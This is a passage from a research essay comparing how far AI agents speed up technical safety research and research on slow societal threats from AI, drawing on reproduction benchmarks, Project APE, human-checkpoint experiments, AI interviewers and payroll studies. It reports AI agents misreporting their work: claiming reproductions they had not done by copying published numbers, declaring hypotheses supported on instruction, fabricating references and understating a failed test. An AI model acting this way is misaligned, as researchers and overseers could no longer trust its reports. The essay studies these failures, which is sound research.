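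Two months later he lowered the estimate to between 1.5 and 2. His team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. He had to think more carefully about which experiments to run, and agents helped less with that. He still believes he originally underestimated how much AI would help safety research, but by less than he had thought. Both estimates are guesses about one project, but they suggest that the speed-up can fall by half or more when experiments become slower and their results less clear, even within the same line of research.

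### Alignment theory and slow threats

Alignment theorists have even less to test their ideas against. A theorist might ask whether a training method would keep a model honest once it was more capable than the people supervising it. Nobody can test this yet, so theorists have to rely on argument. Researchers on slow threats are in a similar position when they decide what counts as a loss of human influence. In both cases, AI could produce plausible arguments faster than people can judge them.

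A theorist can work on alignment without anyone else's permission, so alignment theory could speed up almost immediately if AI became good at judging arguments. With such AI, a researcher studying how companies make decisions might also settle on a definition of human influence much sooner, but would still need the companies' cooperation.

This makes alignment theory a useful comparison for proposition (b), that the gap comes from the need for field data, institutional knowledge, trust and legitimacy. If AI speeds up alignment theory much more than research on slow threats, dependence on outside people becomes a more likely cause. If AI speeds up neither much, the lack of a clear test may be enough to explain why.

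## Societal research from existing data

To study how companies make decisions, a researcher needs their cooperation, but governments and archives already publish data on many other aspects of society, including employment figures, tax receipts, court records and decades of survey answers. A study that uses these data can skip getting people's consent and collecting evidence from them. Most of the remaining work is reading, programming and writing, which AI agents can do quickly. These studies are therefore the best place to look for evidence against proposition (a), that AI speeds up technical safety research more than research on slow societal threats.

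Individual examples suggest very large time savings. In *Claude Code 29*, the economist Scott Cunningham had an agent write a complete paper on marijuana legalisation and the labour market, using real government data, in about three and a half hours while he watched Netflix. *The Train Has Left the Station*, an essay by Messing and Tucker (2026), describes a 20-page analysis that took less than an hour. If an economist would need three months, or about 480 working hours, to write a paper as good as Cunningham's by hand, the speed-up would be well over 100-fold.

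The difficulty is getting work of equal quality from agents. Most studies of agents in social science measure the quality of the work, not how long it takes. They suggest that quality depends heavily on how much of the study someone else has already designed.

### Rerunning published studies

An agent has the fewest decisions to make when it reruns a published study with the original data and code. Rerunning a study can still take a person days, because old code often needs software that is no longer available or refers to folders that existed only on its author's computer.

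*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agents received the data and code with identifying details removed, and could install software but not search the web. Claude Code completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and OpenAI's Codex completed 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest level of an earlier benchmark, which also covered computer science and medicine.

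Memorization probably does not explain these results. Claude Code could name the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers, and it did about as well on papers published after its training data ended. But Alizadeh and colleagues used only results that came out the same in three manual runs, apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. The scores therefore measure how well agents handle complete materials, which many published studies don't provide.

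Both agents identified all ten impossible tasks. When they also received the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the expected number from the paper. If someone had relied on it to check published research, it would have reported that some results held up when it had not reproduced them.

An earlier experiment did compare agents with people, and AI did badly. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, had human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams check published social science. The AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of the studies, found fewer errors and took longer than the other teams. The AI-assisted teams did no better than the human-only teams, and they detected fewer major errors. However, Brodeur and colleagues circulated their first results in January 2025,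 before the agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested existed, so the finding on speed is probably out of date. The finding about missed errors may still hold, since it concerns how carefully people check work when an AI is helping them.

### Giving agents and economists the same question

In what RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) calls a Federal Reserve working paper, Serafin Grundl gave three AI agents and 146 teams of human researchers the same data and asked them to estimate how DACA, a US programme that lets some immigrants who arrived as children work legally, affected full-time employment. In the first task, they designed the study themselves. In the second, Grundl prescribed the research design but left many choices open. In the third, he also supplied cleaned data and a tightly specified method.

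According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), the agents and the humans generally obtained similar median estimates. The agents' estimates varied considerably from run to run, but the humans produced more of the very high and very low ones. Grundl then had three AI models review 300 groups of submissions, each with one human entry and three from agents. All three ranked the human entries last on average. Two of them reviewed work by agents built on their own models, but the third, Google's Gemini, gave the same ranking.

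Nobody knows the true effect of DACA, so similar medians show only that agents reach the answers economists usually reach. RM Compare, which sells software for marking by comparison, warns that the agents' tighter clustering can be a danger. If the prescribed method contains a mistake, a hundred agents may agree on the same wrong answer, whereas a few of the human teams might reach a different one.

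Agents can also draw different conclusions from the same numbers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) used agents to repeat an exercise in which 73 research teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, all using identical data. In twenty independent runs, the agents' estimates and conclusions were broadly consistent with those of the human teams. Codex used as wide a range of methods as the teams, and Claude Code used a wider range. But when instructed to select results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates stayed essentially the same.

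A reader could catch this distortion by looking at the estimates instead of the summary. That would be harder in research on slow threats, where people may agree on a trend but disagree about what it means. If workers' share of national income fell by two percentage points, a researcher would still have to argue that this meant a loss of influence, and an agent could apparently argue for whichever conclusion its instructions favoured.

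### How Project APE writes a paper

In both of these experiments, people chose the question and supplied the data. AI agents do both in Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), run by the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich. According to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched the project to automate the evaluation of public policies, most of which are never rigorously evaluated.

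Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* and Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, describe the process:

1. Claude Code proposes questions about the effects of particular policies, and other models rank them.
2. It writes programs that download public data, such as surveys and administrative statistics. Nobody collects data by hand.
3. It writes and runs the statistical analysis.
4. It drafts the paper.
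5. Other models review the draft and audit the code, and Claude Code revises the paper. The project uses 11 models from seven providers for ranking, reviewing and judging.
6. The paper enters a tournament against other APE papers and articles from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. A judge model compares two papers at a time without being told which is AI-generated.

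The tournament gives each paper an estimated quality, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which shrinks as the paper is in more matches. It ranks papers by μ − 3σ so that a paper can't reach the top after a few lucky wins. For example, a paper with an estimate of 30 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 24, and ranks above one with an estimate of 33 and an uncertainty of 4, which scores 21.

By 13 April 2026, APE had produced 1,000 papers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that human papers won 82.9% of their matches against AI papers, so the AI papers won about 17%. In February, the AI papers had won 3.5%. The project changed its judge model in between, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the new judge.

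The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is a small model made to process large volumes cheaply. Hiding who wrote each paper may not be enough, because the judge could have been trained on the published articles or earlier drafts. Zampa suggests adding human judges as a check. Without them, it is hard to know how well a win reflects a paper's value to an economist or a government.

An AI judge favours the human papers here, whereas Grundl's AI reviewers ranked people last, but the human work in the two studies was very different. APE's agents compete with articles that two leading journals had accepted, written by researchers who had chosen the question and found suitable data themselves. Grundl gave his human teams the question and the data. Agents seem to compare much better with people when somebody else has chosen both.

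### Ideas and execution

Li tried to measure how much the choice of question explains the weakness of the AI papers. He compared 912 of them with 41 human papers from the tournament. To score the ideas separately, he had a model condense each paper's abstract and introduction into 120 to 150 words on the question, the gap in knowledge, the proposed method and the claimed contribution. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that each idea was "exceptional". The average probability was 47.1% for the human papers and 16.5% for the AI papers.

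For execution, Li had the same model that judges the tournament score each full paper from 1 to 5 on six dimensions.

| Dimension | AI papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for identifying cause and effect | 3.69 | 4.41 |
| Statistical methods | 3.71 | 4.24 |
| Robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Data quality | 4.03 | 4.85 |
| Explanation of why the effect occurs, and where else it would hold | 3.32 | 4.20 |
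| Writing | 4.58 | 4.88 |

The agents did robustness checks, which mostly involve repeating an analysis with small changes, as thoroughly as people. They were furthest behind in explaining why an effect occurs. The gap in data quality may exist partly because APE's agents can use only data that a program can download, whereas economists can apply for confidential tax or employment records. Faster agents would not close that part of the gap, because the agency that holds the records has to approve the application.

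The overall gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li concludes that ideas account for about 71% of the difference in quality. That figure is 2.23 divided by the sum of the two gaps, and different models scored ideas and execution, so it is weak evidence of how much the papers would improve if the agents had better ideas. A paper's execution score correlated more strongly with its tournament rank (0.40) than its idea score did (0.22). The models that scored the ideas were also trained mainly on management research and learned to associate quality with prestigious journals, where all of the human papers had appeared.

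Only seven of the 912 AI papers, or about one in 130, beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. About a quarter of the human papers would be expected to do so, since the two scores are almost unrelated. If each AI paper took three and a half hours, as Cunningham's did, a single agent would produce one paper of this standard in about 19 days of running time, and many agents could work at once. By these scores, AI could produce good papers very quickly even though most of its papers are mediocre. But somebody would have to find the good one among the 130, and so far only models have rated them.

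A less demanding standard may be fairer. Cunningham thinks the relevant question is whether AI papers could get past the editors of specialist journals, where most economists publish. By Li's scores, 76 of the AI papers (8.3%) beat the bottom quarter of the human papers on both measures, and those human papers came from two of the most selective journals in economics.

The agents also rely heavily on difference-in-differences, which is the main method in 74% of the AI papers and 24% of the human ones. It compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. If employment rises by three points in states that pass a law and by two points in states that don't, the estimated effect is one point, assuming employment would have changed equally in both groups without the law. Li suggests that this habit also limits the questions agents come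 up with, since they look for policies that suit the method.

### Human checkpoints

Agents are getting better at avoiding visible failures, such as programs that crash. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) found in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* that letting a model run and revise its code, instead of only writing it, raised its success rate on 40 statistical programming tasks from 79% to 97%. However, this removed only some of the wrong estimates, and a wrong estimate from a program that runs normally is more dangerous to a researcher than an error message.

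In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether a better-organised workflow can prevent such errors. They ran 100 research projects in which a model did everything, including writing the code. In another 100, the same model proposed questions, criticised research designs and drafted papers, but fixed, reproducible code prepared the data and calculated the results. A person had to approve each of these projects when the model chose a question, when it settled on a way to identify cause and effect, and before publication. Three experts assessed all 200 projects without knowing which system had produced each one.

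The experts found critical failures in 72% of the projects without these controls and 16% of those with them. Invented references and other fabrications were the main failure in 21 of the uncontrolled projects and three of the controlled ones. The research itself improved less. The share of projects with a credible way of identifying cause and effect rose from 31% to 65%, so more than a third still lacked one. Not all of these counted as critical failures, because Zhu and colleagues counted a failure only when a serious defect survived in work that had been approved or passed on.

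One project tried to estimate how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing insured rural residents with people in cities. Difference-in-differences and similar methods require the two groups to have followed parallel trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test showed that they had not. The model's early drafts understated this problem. The problem was given more weight in later rounds of review, and the person in charge eventually refused to approve the paper. The refusal prevented a false claim, but the project produced no finding about the scheme.

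Zhu and colleagues also ran 80 projects to separate the effect of the human checkpoints from that of the fixed code. The table gives the share of the 20 projects in each cell that failed.

| | With human checkpoints | Without human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and calculations | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Fixed code alone cut the failure rate from 70% to 35% without taking any of a researcher's time during the project. Adding people reduced it further, but the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each cell had so few projects. The result suggests that researchers can avoid many errors without checking everything themselves, which is encouraging for speed.

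Zhu and colleagues did not record how long people spent at the checkpoints, so nobody can calculate the speed-up from their results. As an invented example, suppose a project takes 100 hours by hand and AI does everything except ten hours of checking. The speed-up could then approach 10. But if only 65% of projects end with a credible design, the researcher spends about 15 hours checking per credible design, and the limit falls to 6.5. This generously assumes that a researcher working alone would always find a credible design. Even 6.5 is close to the speed-up of 6.9 in the earlier example of a project that AI can mostly automate.

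### Topics with a thin literature

Most of this evidence comes from well-studied subjects such as employment, immigration and health insurance. Much less has been written about slow threats from AI, and agents may do worse with fewer studies to imitate.

Zampa tested this idea on APE's papers. He used a model to turn each paper's abstract into a list of numbers, so that abstracts on similar topics had similar lists, and compared it with 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. For each APE paper, he took the 100 most similar abstracts and calculated how crowded its surroundings were:

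density = average of exp((similarity − 1) / τ)

An identical abstract has a similarity of 1 and contributes 1 to the average. With τ at 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.7 contributes only 0.05. A paper therefore scores high if many earlier papers have very similar abstracts.

Among the AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in density was associated with a gain of 45 Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). That would give a paper a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. This advantage of a familiar topic was modest compared with the average gap of 480 points between human and AI papers.

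The corresponding gain among the human papers was only 11 points. Zampa takes this as a sign that familiar topics help agents write better papers, and that the judge does not simply prefer familiar topics. But there were only 41 human papers, and the interval ran from a loss of 34 points to a gain of 56, so people might benefit from familiar topics as much as agents do. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant on the tournament's μ − 3σ score but not on the Elo scale.

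The experiment by Zhu and colleagues offers some independent support. Without controls, the model failed in 88% of projects that used population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which appear in almost no medical literature, and in 64% of those that used UK Biobank, one of the best-known health datasets. With controls, the rates were 16% and 12%. AI assistants may therefore need more supervision with unfamiliar data but still be able to analyze it. However, each rate comes from only 25 projects, and familiarity did not consistently predict failure. The model failed more often with a Chinese nutrition survey than with a survey of older people that has a third as many mentions in the literature.

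If these findings carry over to slow threats, agents will help less with questions such as whether citizens are losing influence over a state that no longer depends on their labour. Nobody appears to have tested this. But some research on slow threats may resemble existing work. Economists have written a great deal about automation, wages and taxation, and political scientists about turnout and lobbying. An agent could draw on this work to measure one step in the loss of influence, even if it had few examples to follow when interpreting the whole process.

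Difference-in-differences, the method the agents use most often, could be a greater obstacle than the thin literature. It works best when a change begins on a known date and leaves some people unaffected. Slow threats have no single triggering event, and AI may spread through a whole economy within a few years. Researchers can still use the method on parts of the problem, such as comparing courts that adopt an AI system early with courts that adopt it later. It is much less useful for estimating what happens once nearly every court has one, because no comparison group remains.

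Some researchers are already using agents for questions close to these. Roots of Progress Institute's *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* describes a new laboratory whose fellows use Claude Code to study how rapid advances in AI affect governance and politics. The author calls the progress in its first two months astonishing. The tenfold speed-up in the title is an unmeasured claim. An OpenAI grant funds the essay's series, although the institute keeps editorial control.

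Agents may help most with regular monitoring. Many governments already publish figures on wages, tax receipts and school budgets, which are relevant to the tax argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Once researchers agree on how to analyse these figures, an agent could repeat the analysis for dozens of countries whenever new ones come out, using fixed code for the calculations, with a person reviewing unexpected changes. Few researchers would want to do that by hand every three months. Governments do not publish comparable figures on how many major corporate decisions AI makes, so agents cannot monitor that until somebody collects the data.

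## Collecting new evidence on slow societal change

Governments do not publish figures on whether officials still use their own judgement, so researchers have to collect them. Collecting them involves three delays that a study of published data mostly avoids. Researchers need permission from whoever controls the people or the records, and then have to reach the people and get their answers. If the question is about change, they also have to wait for the change to happen.

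### A 38-month study

Suppose a city's benefits office is about to give its staff an AI system that recommends whether to approve each claim. A researcher wants to know whether officials who rely on it lose the ability to decide claims without it. Getting permission from the office and consent from its staff takes 6 months. The researcher spends a month testing the officials on a set of past claims without AI, waits 24 months, and spends another month retesting them. Analysis and writing take 6 months, so the whole study takes 38 months.

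If AI does the analysis and writing 20 times as fast, they take 0.3 months instead of 6. The whole study then takes 32.3 months, which is only 1.18 times as fast. The other rows of the table include this saving and add others.

| What changes | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the analysis and writing 20 times as fast | 32.3 | 1.18 |
| AI also gives and marks both rounds of tests in almost no time | 30.3 | 1.25 |
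| The researcher also tests four times as many officials and waits half as long | 18.3 | 2.1 |
| The researcher doesn't have to wait, because a usable baseline already exists | 6.3 | 6.0 |

The third row assumes that the officials' scores fall at a steady rate. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people tested, so testing four times as many officials would halve it. The researcher could then detect a decline half as large, which would appear after 12 months instead of 24. Cheap AI testing makes the larger sample affordable, but the office has to employ that many officials. If officials instead keep their skills for 18 months and then lose them quickly, the 12-month study would find no decline and give false reassurance.

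For the last row, the researcher can use earlier test results if the office happened to test its officials two years ago, before it introduced the system. If it didn't, the researcher could compare officials who have used AI for two years with officials in another city who have never used it. That comparison is weaker, because the two groups may have differed from the start, and it requires permission from a second city.

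In this example, finding an existing baseline saves far more time than any improvement in the AI assistant. But most of the evidence on AI and data collection is about the second delay, reaching people.

### AI-led interviews

An AI interviewer asks open questions in a chat window and writes follow-up questions based on the answers. Interviewers' time is expensive, so social scientists have traditionally had to choose between long conversations with a few people and short questionnaires for many. An AI interviewer might let them have long conversations with many people.

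Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) describe their experiment in *Can AI interview?* as the first direct comparison of the data that AI and human interviewers collect. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with an AI or a human interviewer about times they had needed help with their studies. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide in the same chat window, and the students knew which they had. The AI was a small open-weight model with seven billion parameters that ran on the researchers' own machines, so no outside company received the answers. It could write follow-up questions but not replace the main ones.

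| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Average text from each student | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average length of an answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
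| How relevant the answers were (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI interviews were no shorter, because the AI used the time it saved to ask more questions. The AI saves the interviewer's time, but the students still gave up half an hour each. If the researcher in the invented example interviewed officials every month for two years, each official would lose about 12 hours of work, and the office might well refuse.

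The differences in answer length and specificity could be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial advantage for human interviewers, of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale for specificity. The number of questions partly reflects the maximum that the guide allowed, which seven of the 20 AI interviews reached.

The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and a text chat gave them little chance to build rapport. Guven and colleagues expect people to have a larger advantage face to face, and advise against replacing expert interviewers. But their model was tiny by current standards, and a better one would probably write better follow-up questions and might malfunction less often. On the first day, the AI repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long passages unrelated to the topic. Guven and colleagues discarded all four of that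 day's AI interviews and revised the system.

They did not measure candour. The skipped questions are the closest thing to evidence about it, but they are hard to interpret. Students may have found it easier to refuse a machine, treated the chat like a survey, or tired of the many follow-ups. Someone who finds it easier to refuse a machine might also find it easier to tell it something embarrassing. An official who has stopped checking the AI's recommendations might admit this more readily to a chatbot than to a professor, or might worry that a manager would read the transcript.

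Willingness to talk to an AI is easier to measure. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) asked 66 people about their experience of being interviewed by one. Only 11% rated the absence of a human researcher negatively. On a question comparing AI and human interviewers, which the paper calls ambiguous, 38% leaned towards the human, 20% leaned towards the AI and the rest chose the midpoint. All of them had taken part in an AI interview, so the figures exclude people who would have refused.

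### Eighty thousand interviews in a week

Anthropic has used AI interviewers on a far larger scale. It first tested its tool, a version of Claude, on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about their hopes and concerns for AI. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. If each interview lasted half an hour, a thousand people working full-time would have needed about a week to conduct them all. The tool also sorted the answers into themes and picked out quotations, although Anthropic has researchers validate and interpret the results.

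This is a very large gain in throughput, but the study could reach only people who already had an account. It missed those who avoid AI, can't get access to it or use only a competitor's product. People who have lost work or influence to AI may never have used it themselves. A larger sample reduces random error but not this bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that account holders make up 10% of a population, and that 60% of them feel AI gives them more say over their lives, compared with 30% of everyone else. Interviews with 80,000 account holders would give 60%, with a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, while the true figure for the population would be 33%.

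Anthropic also questioned its own customers through its own product, which may have affected what they were willing to say. Comparing such answers with behaviour is one way to check them. Anthropic's privacy terms allow it to combine interview responses with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude, and to share responses with outside researchers. The combined data could show whether groups of people who say they use AI only for advice in fact let it make their decisions. A university researcher with an AI interviewer but no usage records could not make this comparison.

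### Simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer as a given person or group would. It needs no recruitment and can answer any number of questions, so it could cut the time spent reaching people to almost nothing. It might even seem to remove the need to follow officials for two years, since a researcher could ask a model to answer as an official who has used AI for that long.

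Researchers usually validate such a method by putting the same questions to real people and comparing the answers. This can show that a model reproduces the attitudes people held when they answered, which is useful if those attitudes are stable but gives much less assurance if they are still changing. In another invented example, 70% of officials trusted their own judgement over the AI's in 2024, and 55% do in 2027. A model trained mostly on text from 2024 and earlier estimates 68%. A researcher who checked the model against the 2024 survey would find it accurate to within two points and might then use it for 2027, when it would be wrong by 13 points. To discover the error, the researcher would have to survey officials in 2027, which is the work the simulation was supposed to replace.

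Training a newer model on more recent text would help, but only after people had noticed a change and written about it. People often misjudge how AI affects their own work, as the software developers in METR's 2025 trial did. An official whose skills are fading might sincerely write that they are as good as ever, and a model that imitated the official perfectly would repeat the mistake. The invented study avoids this problem by testing officials' skills.

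Simulated answers are more useful for rehearsing interviews. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes a simulated environment for testing AI interviewers. It measures how much material relevant to the research question each interview produces, and uses a language model to flag leading or unclear questions. Finding such faults before the baseline interviews would avoid wasting real officials' time, though the simulated answers would not be evidence about the officials.

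### Conversations a company already has

Some recent studies of slow threats moved quickly because a company had already recorded what people did. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that the assistant was weakening people's control over their own beliefs and choices. It appeared in January, within about six weeks of the last conversation. Some of its authors work at Anthropic, and another, Raymond Douglas, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

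Sharma and colleagues define a situation as disempowering to the extent that a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A chat rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each problem. A conversation has this potential if, for example, a user asks Claude whether their partner is abusive and accepts its verdict without further thought. The harm has happened if the user sends a message that Claude wrote and later regrets it because "it wasn't me".

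A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as those about purely technical work. A larger one rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each problem. The system then grouped descriptions of similar behaviour and summarised them, so researchers could study the patterns without reading private chats. In this kind of research, AI can therefore improve access to evidence as well as speed up reading, because a company may allow automated analysis of conversations it would not let people read. In tests, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, and the filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

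Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems, compared with less than 1% in software development. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users had apparently adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues regard these as lower bounds, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

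The study analysed each conversation separately, so it could not show whether someone who asked for a script in December was asking for one every day by March. It covered one company's assistant and almost nothing of the users' lives outside the chat. Its definition of disempowerment is also narrower than the loss of influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Sharma and colleagues describe as more permanent and structural. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. By this standard, an official who could no longer decide a claim without AI might not count as disempowered.

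Sharma and colleagues also examined whether the problem was growing. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which the company keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but users may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. A random sample of conversations from 2024 would have partly settled which explanation is right. When a company deletes old conversations, even for good reasons such as privacy, it may also delete the baseline that a later study needs.

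Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with the potential to disempower them, a pattern a survey might have missed. People may therefore report being satisfied with the conversations that worry researchers.

### Payroll records

A company's records can also show how a change unfolds over several years. ADP, a payroll company, serves firms that employ more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to study employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They first published the study in August 2025 and updated it in August 2026 with data up to June. Their main sample covers firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million employees.

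They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divided them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them.

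By the same measure, the gap was 15% a year earlier. The first version of the study gave a headline figure of 13%, but that came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, so comparing it with 19% would exaggerate how much the gap has grown.

If AI is responsible, this could be an early part of the tax chain in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which leads from lost wages to lost political influence. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The payroll records show a worker's occupation but not whether the employer uses AI. Exposed jobs also tend to require a degree, and adjusting for this cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from about 18% to 9%. The smaller gap may mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. It may also mean that AI is best at replacing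 knowledge people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

Another possible explanation was that employment in exposed jobs was returning to normal after booming during the pandemic. Testing this required data from before ChatGPT appeared. A smaller sample going back to 2018 showed that their relative employment had already returned to roughly its old level by November 2022, and then kept falling for more than three years.

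The ADP sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. A national survey suggests a much smaller change between 2022 and 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers over that period was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. The payroll records also don't show whether the young people these firms did not hire found work elsewhere, stayed in education or gave up looking, or whether they feel they have lost influence.

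AI contributed only a little to the speed of this study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used model-generated ratings to classify occupations, but the employment records ADP had been collecting for years saved them the most time. They still had to wait a year to learn that the gap had widened by four percentage points.

### A legal right to data

Anthropic and ADP both chose to allow these studies. In the European Union, researchers can also get some data through a legal process when a company doesn't want to share it. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that it contains two separate rights. Since 2023, researchers who meet certain conditions have been able to ask a platform for data that is already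 public on its site. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply to national regulators for access to non-public data. For both, the research must concern "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and public debate.

In August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT, as a very large search engine, to the list of services that Article 40 covers, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the law has no separate category for AI services. Outside researchers might now be able to ask OpenAI for the kind of records that Sharma and colleagues got from Anthropic, though regulators would have to decide how far a law written for platforms and search engines applies to private conversations.

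The best published figure for how long an application takes is 114 days, from an application that was rejected. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don’t succeed* that their team applied for TikTok data to study how paid influencers and live streams had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, rejected the application on 19 February 2026. The decision took about 80 working days, which is the period the rules specify. If the team applied again and the second decision took as long, the two decisions alone would take seven and a half months, more than the six months allowed for access in the invented study, and the team would still have to get the data from TikTok.

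The application failed on five of seven criteria. For example, the team had not proved that its members qualified as researchers, partly because it submitted documents in the wrong language. It also had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods it requested. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise applicants to treat the process as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

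An AI assistant could probably have caught the language problem and helped draft a better justification. Succeeding on the first application saves months, so this may be one of AI's more valuable uses in this kind of research. But AI could not have shortened the 80 working days the regulator spent on its own assessment. It might even lengthen the queue if easier applications lead many more people to apply. Most of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland, and Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that the Irish regulator already carries most of the burden with limited resources.

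Nobody seems to have published how long a successful application takes. By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). After approving a researcher, the regulator has to send the platform a formal request for the data. In a 2026 article, the Irish law firm Matheson was still expecting the Irish regulator to send its first request.

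The right to public data has existed for longer, but some platforms have resisted it. X, formerly Twitter, accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to the Commission decision cited in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The decision treats taking more than two months to process a request as an unlawful delay, the German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Digital Services Act*.

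Courts have sometimes moved faster than the companies. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the campaign group Democracy Reporting International access to public data before the Hungarian elections. The group had lost a similar case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. In July, the Commission accepted X's promise to provide free access and process applications faster. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that this will be enough, citing a tracker of researchers' applications in which X had granted no applicant direct access.

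These rights would not help the researcher who wants to test benefits officials. Article 40 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, so it gives no access to a city office or an ordinary employer. The office can refuse, and even if it agrees, each official can decline to take the test.

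## Institutional knowledge, trust and political legitimacy

Even if the benefits office agrees to the study and its officials take the test, the researcher has to know enough about the office to measure the right thing, the officials have to answer candidly, and people who disagree about AI have to accept the result. According to proposition (b), research on slow threats moves slowly because of these needs and the need for field data. AI can already partly meet some of these needs, but in a few cases it makes them harder to meet.

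### What the files leave out

The office's manual might require an official to review every claim before approving the AI's recommendation. But the staff all know that supervisors count closed cases at the end of the month, and that nobody reads the files in the last week. A researcher who had only the manual and the computer log would record those approvals as human decisions, and the study would finish on time but reach the wrong answer. Institutional knowledge therefore matters most when researchers choose a measure and when they interpret the results.

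Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), which proposes a company-wide AI system, gives as examples how senior negotiators close deals, how controllers decide what to approve, and which client-specific exceptions lie behind a contract. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) adds that such knowledge is embedded in routines, tools and social networks, so it rarely transfers to another organisation. Both papers propose ways of giving AI systems this knowledge, but neither measures how much of it is unwritten. People also leave things out of documents because colleagues already know them, because writing takes time, or because few managers would want them on record, such as the fact that nobody reads the files.

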